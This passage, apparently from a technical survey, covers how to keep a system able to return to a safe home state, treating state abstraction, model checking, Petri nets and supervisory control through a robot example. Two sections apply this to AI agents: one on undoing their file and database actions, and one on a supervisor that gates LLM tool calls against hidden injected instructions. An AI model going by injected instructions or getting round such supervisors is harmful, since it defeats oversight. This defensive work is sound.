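X is a problem because the robot's past still affects what happens next. "Back" leads from X to D with probability 1 if the robot has just come from the dock, but 0.9 if it has just jumped from the ledge. Vereecken and colleagues give a starker example with five states. When they merge two of the states, the same action leads to a given state with probability 1 after one history and 0 after another.

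Kemeny and Snell's "lumpability" condition from 1960, which *The Critical Horizon* (2026) applies to state abstraction, excludes such cases. For an MDP, it allows s and t to share a class only if, for every action a and every class C,

$$\sum_{u \in C} p(s, a, u) = \sum_{u \in C} p(t, a, u).$$

In words, the current class and the action must determine the probabilities of the next class. States that differ only in their step count can share a class. H with 5 units of charge and H with none cannot, because the robot can move only in the first. H and P cannot either, because "back" leads to D from only one of them.

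This condition is not enough by itself, because a model that merges all five states into one also satisfies it, since the next class is always the same. *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that collapsing everything still gives a "Markov" representation that suffices for predicting the next abstract state. To check return, the designer must also require that all the states in a class have the same "home" label.

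The target can leave out details that the model must record. In the box-pushing example of Krakovna and colleagues, the designer wants the push to the right to count as reversible and the push into a corner to count as irreversible. A target that leaves out the agent's position gives this result. The model must still record that position, because the agent can only push the box from the side where it stands.

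If the target ignores something relevant, however, the agent may be able to undo each of two steps separately but not both in a row. Suppose the robot starts at the dock with 3 units of charge and cannot recharge, and the target ignores charge. It drives to H, which leaves 2 units, and could undo this step by taking "back". Instead it takes "ramp" and arrives at R with 1 unit, enough to undo that step by climbing back to H. But the climb leaves the battery flat, so the robot can't get from H to the dock. This cannot happen if equivalent states pass the lumpability test, because the agent then has the same options in each of them.

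### Undoing the actions of AI agents

AI agents that change files and databases raise the same problem in practice. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort the actions of such agents into five classes, from "no effect" to "irreversible". For an action to count as exactly restorable, it must meet three requirements:

1. Someone or something has recorded the earlier state in full.
2. The person or agent responsible can already write that state back without anyone else's help.
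3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state, since no backup can undo a disclosure.

Recording the state "in full" still requires deciding what counts as part of it. For Git, which stores successive versions of a project's files, Waghmare and Sufi compare the latest commit (saved version) on the branch, the staging area (changes selected for the next commit), the working files and the markers of an unfinished merge. They leave out timestamps and Git's log of earlier branch positions. For SQLite, a database program, they compare tables and rows but not the layout of the file on disk. Some exclusions like these are unavoidable, because undoing a commit adds an entry to Git's log. If the state included the log, no undo could restore the earlier state, just as with the step counter.

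The file experiment used four versions of a text file, four scenarios and three recovery methods, giving 48 observations. In three of the scenarios, the agent edited the file and the experimenters then tried to undo the edit.

| After the agent's edit | Restore the saved copy | Restore only if nobody has changed the file since | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further edit | original restored | original restored | original restored |
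| Later edit to another paragraph | later edit lost | file left alone | only the agent's edit removed |
| Later edit to the same line | later edit lost | file left alone | file left alone |

All four versions of the file gave the same results. In the remaining scenario, no saved copy was available, and the system withheld the agent's edit.

Restoring the saved copy always returns the file to its initial state, so it would pass any test that checks only for that. But it also erases any changes a colleague has made since the copy was saved. The better target is the state the file would be in if the agent had never edited it, which matches the initial state only when nobody else has changed the file.

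Waghmare and Sufi tested six tools for Git and SQLite in 16 scenarios, each with two sets of test data. Repeating all 32 observations gave the same outcomes. Seven scenarios ended in the initial state. In two of these, the tool had only read data. In a third, the agent created a table, another user added a row to it, and the recovery dropped the table. This returned the database exactly to its initial state but destroyed the other user's work.

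Two of the failures left something behind or lost something small:

- **A dropped table.** If a table numbers its rows with SQLite's AUTOINCREMENT option, SQLite creates an internal table to keep track of the numbers. Dropping the agent's table leaves the internal one behind, empty.
- **An undone merge.** Resetting an ordinary commit restored everything in the comparison. When the commit had completed a merge, the same reset restored the branch, the staging area and the files, but not the merge markers.

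Comparing only user tables and project files would miss both. The empty table will rarely affect what anyone can do next, so a designer can reasonably ignore it. The merge markers matter more because without them Git would record the next commit as an ordinary one instead of a merge.

Other failures came from undo commands whose effect depended on the current state. "Go back one commit" removed a colleague's newer commit from the branch and kept the agent's. A database rollback did nothing, because the tool had already made its update permanent. Saving the old values first worked better, because the experimenters could then restore the agent's row even if someone had changed a different row. If someone had changed the same row, the experimenters' conditional update left that row alone.

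They also closed browser tabs that contained unsaved drafts. Reopening the tab restored text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and none of the three restored text from a rich-text editor. A list of open tabs is therefore not enough to determine whether closing one is reversible.

A permission system may also need to record what the agent has done. Waghmare and Sufi's guard treats a call that can send data out as irreversible once the agent has read data, unless the destination is on an approved list. They replayed 2,158 recorded runs and could link 29 successful attacks to a particular action. The guard would have stopped all 29 for approval, while a simpler rule based on whether a call reads or writes would have stopped 18. In 1,209 harmless runs, the guard would have asked for approval 1,904 times and the simpler rule 1,895 times. The guard stops the 11 additional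 attacks only because it counts web visits as a possible leak.

These experiments are better evidence that particular undo methods can fail than of how often they fail, because Waghmare and Sufi chose the scenarios to test specific claims. The later edits always finished before recovery began, so the experiments did not test simultaneous changes. The researchers also supplied the recovery methods, because their software only classifies actions.

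The classes are also hard to apply. Sufi, working with AI suggestions, reviewed a sample of 150 tools and agreed with the draft label for 75 of the 148 that received a rating, but for only 1 in 31 of those labelled "restorable". Some of the disagreement was about whether outsiders might have seen the change and who could restore the old state, so it concerned the boundary as much as the tools.

### Errors in simplified models

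The full graph is often too large to check, so states have to be merged. Merging can produce errors in both directions, as an example with three states shows. Let D be the home state.

| Arrows | AG EF home at D |
|---|---|
| D → H, H → D, P → P | true |
| the same, plus H → P | false |
| the same, plus H → P and P → D | true |

If the first row describes the real system, a simplified model that adds H → P will lack the property even though the real system has it. If the second row describes the real system, adding P → D gives the model a property that the real system lacks. A merged state usually inherits all the arrows of its members, so merging can cause either error.

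Properties about all paths, such as AG φ for a plain condition φ, are easier to handle. Extra arrows can make such a property fail on the simplified model when it holds in the real system, but they can't make it pass when it doesn't hold, so a pass is reliable. Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, a widely used method for large systems, depends on this. *Input-Based Three-Valued Abstraction Refinement* (Onderka and Ratschan, 2024) points out that the method therefore can't check AG EF, which the paper calls a "recovery property". AG EF can pass wrongly if extra arrows add a path home that doesn't exist, since EF needs only one path, or if missing arrows hide a trap, since AG covers all paths.

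### Matching arrows in both directions

A simplified model gives the right answer if it is bisimilar to the original, meaning that some bisimulation relates their initial states. A bisimulation is a relation between the states of two models in which related states have the same labels and matching arrows. If s is related to t and s has an arrow to s′, then t must have an arrow to some t′ related to s′, and the same must hold with the two models exchanged.

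To see why this preserves AG EF home, suppose that s is related to t and has a path home. Matching that path one arrow at a time gives a path from t to a state related to home, which must also have the label "home". So EF home has the same truth value in related states. Now suppose that one model can reach a trap from its initial state. Matching that path in the other model leads to a state related to the trap, which must also be a trap because EF home is false there too. So AG EF home has the same truth value in both models.

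The robot with a step counter is bisimilar to the five-state robot, by a bisimulation that relates (s, n) to s for every n. No bisimulation can relate H and P to the same state, because H has an arrow to home and P does not.

Matching arrows is enough for possible return. For almost-sure or sure return, the designer must also match actions, so that for every action at s there is an action at t whose possible outcomes fall in the same classes. A threshold such as "return with probability at least 0.9" also depends on the probabilities, which lumpability preserves.

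### Models that can answer "unknown"

A bisimilar model may still be too large. A smaller model can be safe to use if it distinguishes arrows that certainly exist from arrows that only might. Chatzieleftheriou, Bonakdarpour and colleagues (2015), in *Abstract Model Repair*, use two kinds of transition between classes A and B:

- a *must*-transition if every state in A has an arrow to some state in B;
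- a *may*-transition if at least one state in A has an arrow to some state in B.

Every must-transition is also a may-transition. AG EF home evaluates to true if every class reachable by may-transitions can reach home by must-transitions. It evaluates to false if some class reachable by must-transitions cannot reach home even by may-transitions. Otherwise the answer is "unknown". A true or false answer is always correct for the original model.

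Class X contains H and P. H has arrows to D, R and L, while P has an arrow only to itself. The two have no destination class in common, so X has only may-transitions. A route home from X is possible but not certain, so EF home is unknown at X, and AG EF home is therefore unknown at the dock. This is less informative than the earlier result from the merged model, "true", but that result was wrong.

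To get a definite answer, an algorithm splits the class that made the answer indefinite. Here it separates the states of X that have an arrow to D from those that don't, which recovers H and P. The path D, H, L, P then consists of must-transitions and ends in a trap, so the answer is "false". Chatzieleftheriou and colleagues warn that repeated splitting does not always give a definite answer. With some older methods, it can lose results already proved.

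Onderka and Ratschan avoid both problems in finite systems by splitting the inputs instead of the states. Their tool runs a program forwards with each unknown bit marked "unknown". If the result is also "unknown", the tool picks an input bit, tries 0 and 1 separately, and checks again.

The tool found a real error in a program that Onderka and Ratschan had previously used in a physical device. The program adjusts an oscillator by choosing the eight bits of an output value one at a time. They expected that the program could always return to the start of its main loop with output 0. The tool showed in less than 20 seconds that it could not. When the program computes that the last bit should be 0, it never writes the 0 to the output, so the bit stays at 1. Onderka and Ratschan then added irrelevant inputs, which gave the program more than 2⁸⁰ reachable states. The tool found the same error in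 under a minute, with about 17,000 abstract states.

### Infinite and continuous state spaces

In a continuous space, the probability of returning to an exact state may be zero. Suppose the robot drives home along a line and stops at a random point within 10 cm of its target, with all points equally likely. The probability that it stops at any single point, including the target, is 0, so the transition graph would have no arrows and can't be used here.

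The target therefore has to be a region, such as all positions within 1 cm of a target point. The robot stops in this region with probability 0.1 on each attempt. If it can keep trying and its errors are independent, it reaches the region with probability 1, after ten attempts on average. Krakovna and colleagues cite several control methods that likewise require a safe region to remain reachable.

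Requiring the robot to return to a fixed region is safer than requiring it to return to within 1 cm of the state it just left. "Within 1 cm" is not an equivalence relation, because small differences add up, and after 100 returns the robot could be a metre from where it started. The region should also pass the test for merging states. If the charger works only within 5 mm, a 1 cm region fails because it includes both places where the robot can charge and places where it cannot.

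Models with whole-number counts can also have infinitely many states, in which case an algorithm can't search them all. Petri nets are a well-studied example, because a place can hold any number of tokens. According to Best and Esparza's *Existence of home states in Petri nets is decidable*, an algorithm can determine whether a net has any home state, but this problem is at least as hard as deciding whether one marking can reach another. Even where AG EF home holds in a model with infinitely many states, return may not have probability 1.

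Jančar and Leroux (2024), in *On the Home-Space Problem for Petri Nets and its Ackermannian Complexity*, settled the question for a large family of home sets. They consider semilinear sets, which are finite unions of sets of the form

$$\{\, b + k_1 p_1 + \dots + k_m p_m : k_1, \dots, k_m \in \mathbb{N} \,\},$$

where b and the pᵢ are fixed lists of token counts. "Place A holds an even number of tokens" describes such a set. An algorithm can decide whether any given semilinear set is a home set, even if the net may start from any marking in another semilinear set. A result from 1989 had covered only a single starting marking and a narrower class of home sets.

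Jančar and Leroux replace the set of all traps with a simpler set called a "non-reachability core". It contains only traps, and every trap has a path into it, so a set H is a home set exactly when the net cannot reach the core for H. In a finite graph, one state from each terminal component among the traps forms a core. For the robot with home at D, the core is {P}. For a Petri net, they prove that an algorithm can always compute a semilinear core, which reduces deciding whether H is a home set to an ordinary reachability question.

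The problem is decidable, but solving it can be impractical. It is Ackermann-complete, so in the worst case the running time grows like the Ackermann function, faster than any fixed tower of exponentials. In a common version of the function, the values for the arguments (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) are 3, 7 and 61, and the value for (4, 4) has far too many digits to write down. Particular nets can be much easier, and if the number of tokens is limited, the graph is finite and the two-pass check works.

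Adding inhibitor arcs, a small extension to Petri nets, makes the problem undecidable. An inhibitor arc lets a transition fire only when a certain place is empty, so the net can test whether a count is zero. It can then simulate a counter machine, a simple model of computation that can run any program. Melinte and colleagues use this to prove that no algorithm can decide, for every net with inhibitor arcs, whether a given marking is a home marking.

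The proof adds a place that gains a token at every step of the simulated program. The net can remove these tokens only if the program halts, and it can then always reach one particular final marking. If the program never halts, the tokens accumulate forever and the net has no home marking. An algorithm that recognised home markings could therefore decide whether any given program halts, which is impossible.

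## Computing a supervisor that never blocks return

The check for AG EF home shows whether the robot can get trapped, but not which actions to disable if it can. Disabling "ledge" solves the problem, but disabling "back" creates a new one, and finding the right set by trial and error is impractical in a model with thousands of actions. Supervisory control theory, which Ramadge and Wonham founded in the 1980s, provides an algorithm that computes this set. The theory comes from control engineering, where it is used for systems such as production lines and automated warehouses. *Supervisory control and reactive synthesis* (Ehlers, Lafortune and colleagues, 2017) introduces the theory and connects it to temporal logic.

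### Events that a supervisor can forbid

The system under control, called the plant, is a finite automaton

$$G = (X, x_0, X_m, E, \delta)$$

with states X, an initial state x₀, a set X_m of marked states and a set E of events. The function δ gives the next state for each event that can occur in a state. A marked state counts as a completed task. If the system works in cycles, designers often mark the initial state, because a new task can start there.

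A supervisor can forbid controllable events but not uncontrollable ones. A supervisor S assigns to each history σ the set S(σ) of events that it allows next, and this set must contain every uncontrollable event. The plant then determines which allowed event occurs. Ehlers and colleagues compare supervisors to parents, who can rule out options but cannot "make things happen".

To put the robot in this form, we split each action that has more than one possible outcome into a controllable event for the attempt and an uncontrollable event for each outcome. "Climb" leads from R to a new state R′, where the robot is on its way up. From R′, "arrive" leads to H and "slip" leads back to R. "Jump" leads from L to a new state L′. From L′, "land" leads to H and "fall" leads to P. Every other action is a single controllable event. The dock is the only marked state. The automaton includes which outcomes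 can occur but not how likely they are.

*Supervisory control synthesis for multilevel DES with local buses* (2025) lists four objectives for a computed supervisor:

- safety: the controlled system meets every stated requirement;
- controllability: the supervisor forbids only controllable events;
- nonblockingness: the controlled system can always continue to a marked state;
- maximal permissiveness: the supervisor forbids no more than necessary.

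### Nonblocking and the reset property

Let S/G be the plant under the supervisor S. Let L(S/G) be the set of event sequences that it can produce, and L_m(S/G) the set of those that end in a marked state. A bar over a set of sequences adds all their beginnings. The supervisor is nonblocking if

$$\overline{L_m(S/G)} = L(S/G).$$

The left side is always contained in the right side, because every beginning of a possible sequence is itself possible. The condition therefore requires only that every possible sequence can continue to a marked state.

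Ehlers and colleagues state as a lemma that S is nonblocking exactly when every reachable state of S/G has a path to a marked state. This is AG EF home, with the marked states as the home set. The condition excludes both deadlocks, where the system stops in an unmarked state, and livelocks, where it moves forever among states with no path to a marked one. The sequences here are finite, so the pit doesn't need the added arrow to itself that CTL requires.

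Not every set of sequences is one that a supervisor can enforce. If K is the set of sequences that the designer wants to allow, and E_u is the set of uncontrollable events, K is controllable when

$$\overline{K}E_u \cap L(G) \subseteq \overline{K}.$$

In words, no uncontrollable event leads from the beginning of a wanted sequence to something unwanted. Suppose the designer wants all trips that return to the dock without a fall. Some of these trips include a successful jump, and the supervisor cannot forbid "fall" after "jump", so this set is not controllable. Removing the trips that include a jump makes it controllable.

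### Alternating deletions

The algorithm starts with all the states and repeats two steps:

1. Delete every state from which no path through the remaining states leads to a marked state.
2. Delete every state from which an uncontrollable event leads to a deleted state.

The algorithm stops when neither step deletes anything. If the initial state has been deleted, no nonblocking supervisor exists. Otherwise, in each remaining state, the supervisor forbids the controllable events that lead to deleted states and allows all other events.

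| Round | Deleted in step 1 | Deleted in step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | P, which has no exit | L′, because "fall" leads to P |
| 2 | L, because its only event leads to L′ | none |
| 3 | none | none |

The event "ledge" leads from H to L, but the algorithm keeps H because "ledge" is controllable. The supervisor forbids "ledge" at H and nothing else. The algorithm also keeps R′, because a slip leads only to R, from which the robot can try again.

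The removal algorithm for almost-sure return gave the same answer, and it always does for a finite MDP in this form. Both algorithms find the largest set of states from which the agent can reach home by actions whose outcomes all stay in the set. An agent under this supervisor can therefore return with probability 1, as in any finite MDP with the reset property.

Schmuck, Moor and Schmidt, in *A Reactive Synthesis Approach to Supervisory Control of Terminating Processes*, express the deletions as a nested fixed point. In the notation of the CTL check, with Post_u(s) for the states that uncontrollable events lead to from s, it is

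$$\nu Z.\,\mu Y.\,\big(\text{Home} \cup \text{Pre}(Y)\big) \cap \{\, s : \text{Post}_u(s) \subseteq Z \,\}.$$

This computation differs from checking AG EF home in two ways. Only the uncontrollable events have to keep the system inside Z, because the supervisor can forbid the others. The search for Y depends on Z, so the algorithm has to repeat it whenever Z shrinks, whereas the CTL check needs it only once.

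Skipping the repeated search gives wrong answers. Suppose the robot can also wait on the ledge, which leaves it at L. After the algorithm has deleted L′, the robot at L can still wait, but it can no longer get home. Ehlers and colleagues include a simplified algorithm in an appendix that makes this mistake. It searches for paths to marked states only at the start. After that, it deletes an unmarked state only if an uncontrollable event leads from it to a deleted state, or if all its events do. This version would keep L, allow "ledge" and forbid only "jump", so the robot could get stuck waiting on the ledge forever. The standard algorithm, which the main text describes, repeats the search and deletes L.

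The simplified version also never deletes a marked state, although this can be necessary. In a ten-state example, Schmuck and colleagues delete a marked state because an uncontrollable event leads from it to a dead end. If the floor under the dock could collapse and drop the robot into the pit, the algorithm would likewise have to delete the dock, and then every other state.

Schmuck and colleagues keep safe states that the controlled plant should never enter, although textbook versions discard them. Their supervisor therefore still has a sensible rule if the real plant departs from the model and ends up in one of these states.

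### The least restrictive supervisor

Designers usually have requirements besides return. Ehlers and colleagues give the example of a coffee machine. When a customer presses the button, the machine can grind and brew any number of times, in any order, then deliver the cup and return to its idle state, which is marked. The designer wants grinding to come before brewing and permits two recipes: one grind and two brews, or two grinds and three brews. The supervisor can forbid grinding, brewing and delivery, but it cannot stop customers from pressing the button.

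After the button press, the supervisor allows only grinding. After one grind, it allows both brewing and a second grind, because either could still lead to a permitted recipe. Whichever the machine does next settles the recipe, and the supervisor then allows only the remaining steps in order, followed by delivery. If the supervisor could not forbid grinding, it could not prevent a third grind, which neither recipe allows, and the problem would have no solution.

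This supervisor has to count grinds and brews, but the original model of the machine does not record these counts. The algorithm therefore combines the plant with an automaton for the requirements, so that each state of the combined model includes the counts. The supervisor then depends only on the current combined state. If the plant has n states and the requirements have m, the algorithm takes time O(n²m²) in the worst case, or O(nm) if every cycle in the plant contains a marked state.

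If any safe and nonblocking supervisor exists, there is a unique least restrictive one, which allows everything that any of the others allows. It allows an event after a given history if at least one safe and nonblocking supervisor under which that history can occur allows the event. Every history that can occur under this combined supervisor can therefore occur under one of the original ones. That original supervisor allows some path from there to a marked state, and the combined supervisor allows the same path.

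The words "under which that history can occur" are necessary. Suppose event c₂ can occur only after c₁, and the designer wants c₂ never to occur. One supervisor forbids c₁ and allows c₂, which then can't occur. Another allows c₁ and forbids c₂. Both prevent c₂, but a supervisor that allowed every event that either one allows would let c₁ and then c₂ occur.

For the robot, a supervisor that forbids "go" is nonblocking because the robot stays at the dock, which is marked. A supervisor that forbids both "ledge" and "ramp" is also nonblocking. The least restrictive supervisor allows "go", "back" and "ramp", so choosing it rules out the motionless robot, which satisfies AG EF home trivially. Forbidding every controllable event is not always safe. If a passer-by could push the robot into the hall, the robot would be stuck there.

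Sometimes no such supervisor exists. In a small plant from Ehlers and colleagues, an uncontrollable event u and a controllable event c alternate, at most twice each. We can think of u as an order arriving and c as its delivery. The states after each delivery are marked, but the designer accepts only one order followed by one delivery. If the supervisor forbids the first delivery, the system is stuck with an open order. If it allows the delivery, a second order may arrive, which the designer ruled out and the supervisor cannot prevent.

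The algorithm reaches this conclusion by working backwards. No acceptable completion is possible from the state after the second order, so the algorithm deletes that state. It then deletes the state after the first delivery, because an uncontrollable order leads from there to the deleted state. This was the only marked state left, so in the next round the algorithm deletes all the remaining states, including the initial state.

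### Reactive synthesis and linear-time goals

Computer scientists study a similar problem called reactive synthesis, in which an algorithm constructs a program that satisfies a temporal-logic formula whatever inputs the program receives. Reactive synthesis and supervisory control developed largely separately, but Ehlers and colleagues connect them by turning a plant into a graph where the supervisor and the environment take turns.

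In each state x, the supervisor can choose (x, c) for a controllable event c possible there, or (x, ⊥) for no controllable event. From (x, c), the environment picks either c or an uncontrollable event. From (x, ⊥), it can pick only an uncontrollable event, and if there is none, the system stays at x. A plant with n states and m controllable events gives a graph with at most n(m + 2) states. A strategy may keep several choices open at once, just as a supervisor may allow several events. Ehlers and colleagues prove that the least restrictive nonblocking supervisor for the plant corresponds exactly to the least restrictive strategy that enforces AG EF on this graph, with the marked states as the target.

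Reactive synthesis more often starts from linear-time goals, and many of these have no least restrictive solution. Suppose the robot can wait in the hall, the supervisor has forbidden "ledge" and "ramp", and the designer requires that the robot actually come home from every trip. A supervisor that allows at most ten waits per trip meets this requirement, assuming that the robot always takes some allowed action. So does a supervisor with any larger finite limit. But a supervisor that allows everything that any of these allows never forbids waiting, so the robot could wait forever. For any supervisor that works, there is another that also works and allows one more wait, so none is least restrictive.

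AG EF home doesn't have this problem, because "back" stays available after any number of waits. A supervisor that violates AG EF home allows a finite history that ends in a state with no path home, and combining supervisors creates no new finite histories. But it can create a new infinite run that each original supervisor would have cut off at some point, and a single infinite run away from home violates the linear requirement. Linear requirements such as "never enter the pit" don't have this problem either, because a violation of them also appears after a finite history.

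Schmuck, Moor and Majumdar (2019), in *On the relation between reactive synthesis and supervisory control of non-terminating processes*, compare the two fields for systems that run forever. They too note that a least restrictive solution need not exist, so they compute some solution if there is one.

They also point out that goals in reactive synthesis often have the form "if the environment behaves as assumed, the system does its job", which a controller can meet by making the assumption false. For example, if the robot must come home provided that staff keep the doorway clear, it could park in the doorway so that they cannot clear it. Supervisory control adds a requirement that rules this out. The plant and the supervisor must be non-conflicting, which means that at every point both can still achieve their long-run goals.

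Like AG EF home, this requirement cannot be expressed in LTL. The algorithm of Schmuck and colleagues needs four nested fixed points, while ordinary reactive synthesis needs three. In *Supervisory Controller Synthesis for Non-terminating Processes is an Obliging Game*, Majumdar and Schmuck (2020) later showed how to translate the problem into reactive synthesis, so existing tools can solve it by manipulating whole sets of states.

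### Paths that depend on luck or rescue

A nonblocking supervisor keeps a path to a marked state open, but it cannot force the system to take that path. Ware and Malik, in *Supervisory Control with Progressive Events*, point out that even in finite systems, nonblocking guarantees completion only under a fairness assumption.

The path may also depend on an event that the designer would not want to rely on. *Marking Data-Informativity and Data-Driven Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems* (Liu, Fuchiwaki and Cai, 2026) describes a robot that has to reach a goal without entering a danger zone. An uncontrollable disturbance can push the robot off course at locations 1 and 4. At location 4, it would push the robot into the danger zone, so the supervisor must keep the robot out of location 4. At location 1, the supervisor forbids both moves that the robot could choose, one of which leads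 to location 4. The robot can then continue only if the disturbance pushes it to location 5, from which it can reach the goal.

The supervisor is nonblocking and as permissive as possible, but a robot at location 1 is stuck unless a disturbance pushes it. The algorithm allows the move to location 1, even though another route to the goal avoids it, because the algorithm treats a helpful disturbance like any other event.

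Ware and Malik give a similar example with a board game. A supervisor controls a computer player, and the marked states are those where the computer has won or the game has ended without a winner. A nonblocking supervisor avoids positions from which the computer is bound to lose. If the designer adds a reset event that can restart the game at any time, the supervisor may let the computer enter those positions, because the game could be reset and a better second game could still reach a marked state.

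Their remedy is to classify some events as "progressive" and require a path to a marked state using only those events. If the reset is not progressive, the supervisor must again avoid losing positions. Checking this requirement is no harder than the ordinary check, because the backward search ignores the other events.

In a manufacturing example, a user can switch between two types of product. The ordinary supervisor lets the machine make the type that the user has not selected, because it can hold the finished piece until the user changes the selection. If switching is not progressive, the supervisor can no longer rely on the user changing the selection.

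The same distinction helps if staff can lift the robot out of the pit. With "rescue" as an ordinary event, the pit has a path to the dock, so the supervisor allows "ledge". If "rescue" is not progressive, the algorithm deletes P, L′ and L as before. The designer can thus model rescue without letting the robot rely on it.

Malik and Leduc also found that the ordinary check can express most requirements of interest but not all, and they proposed a generalised version for the rest.

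### Supervisors that block each other

Designers of large systems often compute a separate supervisor for each requirement and run them together, so an event occurs only if every supervisor allows it. The combination can block even when each supervisor is nonblocking on its own.

Suppose the robot can also return home from the hall through a tunnel. One supervisor protects the corridor's new floor by forbidding "back", which leaves only the tunnel for the return. Another keeps the tunnel free for deliveries by forbidding the robot to use it, so the robot has to take "back". Each supervisor is nonblocking on its own, but with both running, the robot can leave the dock but cannot return.

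Supervisors that enforce separate requirements can block return together even if each one alone does not. The requirements must all hold at once, so an event is allowed only if *all* the supervisors allow it, and one supervisor may close the path back that another leaves open. The least restrictive supervisor does not have this problem, because it allows an event if *any* of the supervisors it combines allows it.

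In terms of sequences, let L and M be the sets of completed sequences under two supervisors. Schmuck and colleagues call two such sets non-conflicting if

$$\overline{L \cap M} = \overline{L} \cap \overline{M}.$$

The right side contains the histories that both supervisors allow, and the left side contains those that can still reach a completion that both allow. In the example, "go" is in the right side but not the left.

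The designer can avoid conflicts by combining all the requirements and then computing a single supervisor. If both requirements above are mandatory, that supervisor forbids "go", which at least makes the problem obvious. But the number of states can multiply with each requirement, so this may be impractical. *Markov Clustering based Fully Automated Nonblocking Hierarchical Supervisory Control* (2025) instead computes a supervisor for each requirement and, if there are at least three, groups them with a graph-clustering method. This is part of a procedure that makes the whole system nonblocking without treating it as one large model. A designer who has already built separate supervisors can also check AG EF home on the system with all of them running.

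### Marking too many states

The algorithm takes the marked states as given, so its guarantee is useful only if the marks are well chosen. If the pit is marked as well as the dock, the algorithm deletes nothing and the supervisor allows "ledge", just as when the pit is added to the home set. If all states are marked, every supervisor is nonblocking, including one that stops the system in the middle of a job.

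It is easy to mark too many states, because a mark originally meant only that a task was complete. A robot that has delivered its last parcel and run out of charge has finished its job, but that state should be marked only if no one needs the robot again.

Marking two useful states can also weaken the guarantee. Suppose the robot charges at the dock and sends data from the ramp, and the designer marks both D and R. A supervisor that let the robot go to the ramp but then forbade "climb" would count as nonblocking, although the robot could never charge again. The least restrictive supervisor doesn't always prevent this either. Suppose the ramp could break for good before the robot climbed it, leaving the robot stuck at the bottom with a working radio. If that state were marked, the supervisor would still allow the trip.

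Multitasking supervisory control, which de Queiroz, Cury and Wonham developed, solves this by using several sets of marked states, each of which must remain reachable. For the robot, the requirement would be

$$\text{AG}\,(\text{EF at}_D \land \text{EF at}_R).$$

Adding another set of marked states can only make this requirement stricter, whereas adding states to an existing set can only make it weaker.

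### Supervising AI agents

A supervisor does not need to know how the plant chooses among the allowed events, so the choices can come from a person, a fixed program or a machine-learning system. *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (Gu and Zhu, 2026) applies this to AI agents that use large language models to choose which software tools to call. The designer cannot trust the model's choices, because an attacker may have hidden instructions in the text the model reads. Gu and Zhu therefore place a supervisor between the model and its tools. The model's proposed tool calls are controllable events, while the results of those calls and the decisions of human staff are uncontrollable.

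A Petri net models the workflow, and its tokens stand for resources such as approvals and units of budget. Each deployment uses up an approval token, so the agent cannot use the same approval for a second deployment, however persuasive the text of the request is.

Their main example is an agent that patches a program, runs tests and a security scan, obtains human approval and releases the new version. An incident can freeze all releases at any time, and no release may go live during a freeze. If going live is an uncontrollable result of starting the rollout, an incident in between makes a violation unavoidable. Starting the rollout is then like jumping from the ledge, and a safe supervisor has to forbid it. Safe deployment therefore needs a further step that the supervisor can still refuse after the rollout has begun, which a two-phase rollout provides.

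In this model, nonblocking means that the agent can always finish its run, and a finished run stays finished. A run that ends in a live release counts as finished, even though nobody can undo the release. A designer who wants the agent to be able to withdraw a release would have to add that step to the model and choose the marked states accordingly.

Gu and Zhu also question whether the least restrictive supervisor is the best one. In the classical theory, forbidding an event costs nothing, but an AI agent receives a refusal as an error message and may try again, and each attempt requires another run of the model. If the agent proposes a forbidden call with probability q every time, independently of earlier refusals, the expected number of refusals before it proposes something else is

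$$\frac{q}{1-q},$$

which is 1 for q = 0.5, 9 for q = 0.9 and 99 for q = 0.99. A stricter supervisor that keeps the agent out of such situations could avoid most of these refusals. Gu and Zhu prove that the least restrictive supervisor can be worse than a stricter safe one by an arbitrarily large factor.

They therefore add to the model an estimated probability that the agent will propose each action. From this they compute the lowest expected cost of finishing from each state. If the cost is the number of model runs, the improved supervisor refuses an otherwise allowed step exactly when it leads to a state with a higher expected cost. In the release example, they suppose the agent requests a premature deployment only after the tests. The improved supervisor then requires the security scan to come before the tests if the probability of such a request is above 43/60, or about 0.72.

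A wrong estimate makes this supervisor less efficient but not unsafe, because the supervisor only forbids additional steps. Forbidding steps can cause blocking, as with "back", so Gu and Zhu compare only supervisors that are both safe and nonblocking. The safety guarantee applies to the running software only if the Petri net tracks the software correctly and the agent cannot bypass the supervisor.

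*Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for State Avoidance in Discrete Event Systems* (2025) combines supervisory models with an agent that learns by trial and error, and says that combining the two fields is "still in its nascent stages".

Liu and colleagues address the case where the designer has no model of the plant. Their method starts from three sets of data: observed sequences of events, the observed sequences that completed a task, and sequences the designer knows to be impossible. Many plants may fit these data, and the supervisor has to work for all of them.

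In the navigation example, suppose the designer has seen the robot reach the goal once and knows that one particular first move is impossible. This is not enough, because the data don't rule out a disturbance at the start that pushes the robot somewhere unknown. For every point on an acceptable route, the designer has to show that each uncontrollable event either leads along another acceptable route or cannot occur. More observations can add acceptable routes, but no finite number of observations can show that an event cannot occur, so this part of the guarantee has to come from prior knowledge.

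## What ergodicity assumptions say about return

A supervisor can preserve the ability to return only if its designer knows which events can occur. A reinforcement learning agent usually starts without this knowledge and learns what its actions do by trying them. Most guarantees for learning agents therefore assume that no mistake is permanent, and many papers state this assumption by calling the MDP "ergodic". The word has three meanings in this literature, one of which does not concern return.

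### Three meanings of "ergodic"

In papers on safe exploration, "ergodic" usually means communicating, which means that for each ordered pair of states, some policy can reach the second from the first. A finite MDP is communicating exactly when its transition graph is strongly connected.

The textbook meaning is stricter. *Concentration of Cumulative Reward in Markov Decision Processes* (Sayedana, Caines and Mahajan, 2024) calls an MDP recurrent, or ergodic, if *every* policy with one fixed action per state produces a Markov chain that consists of a single recurrent class. A recurrent class is a set of states that the chain never leaves once it enters, and the chain then visits every state in the set infinitely often with probability 1.

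According to *Deterministic MDPs with Adversarial Rewards and Bandit Feedback* (2012), the difference is whether some policy or every policy leads from any state to any other. An agent in a textbook-ergodic MDP gets home under any fixed policy, while an agent in a communicating MDP has to choose a policy that goes there. The robot's MDP without "ledge" is communicating but not ergodic in the textbook sense, because the policy that always takes "ramp" at H never returns to D.

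The third meaning concerns rewards. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, call a reward process ergodic if the average reward of one run over time equals the average over many runs at a single step. The two averages can differ when chance sends runs permanently to different places. Suppose the robot starts on the ledge, always takes "back" at H, and earns one point for each step outside the pit. Nine robots in ten earn one point per step forever, and the tenth falls and earns nothing more. The average over many robots is 0.9 points per step, but each robot's own long-run average is either 1 or 0.

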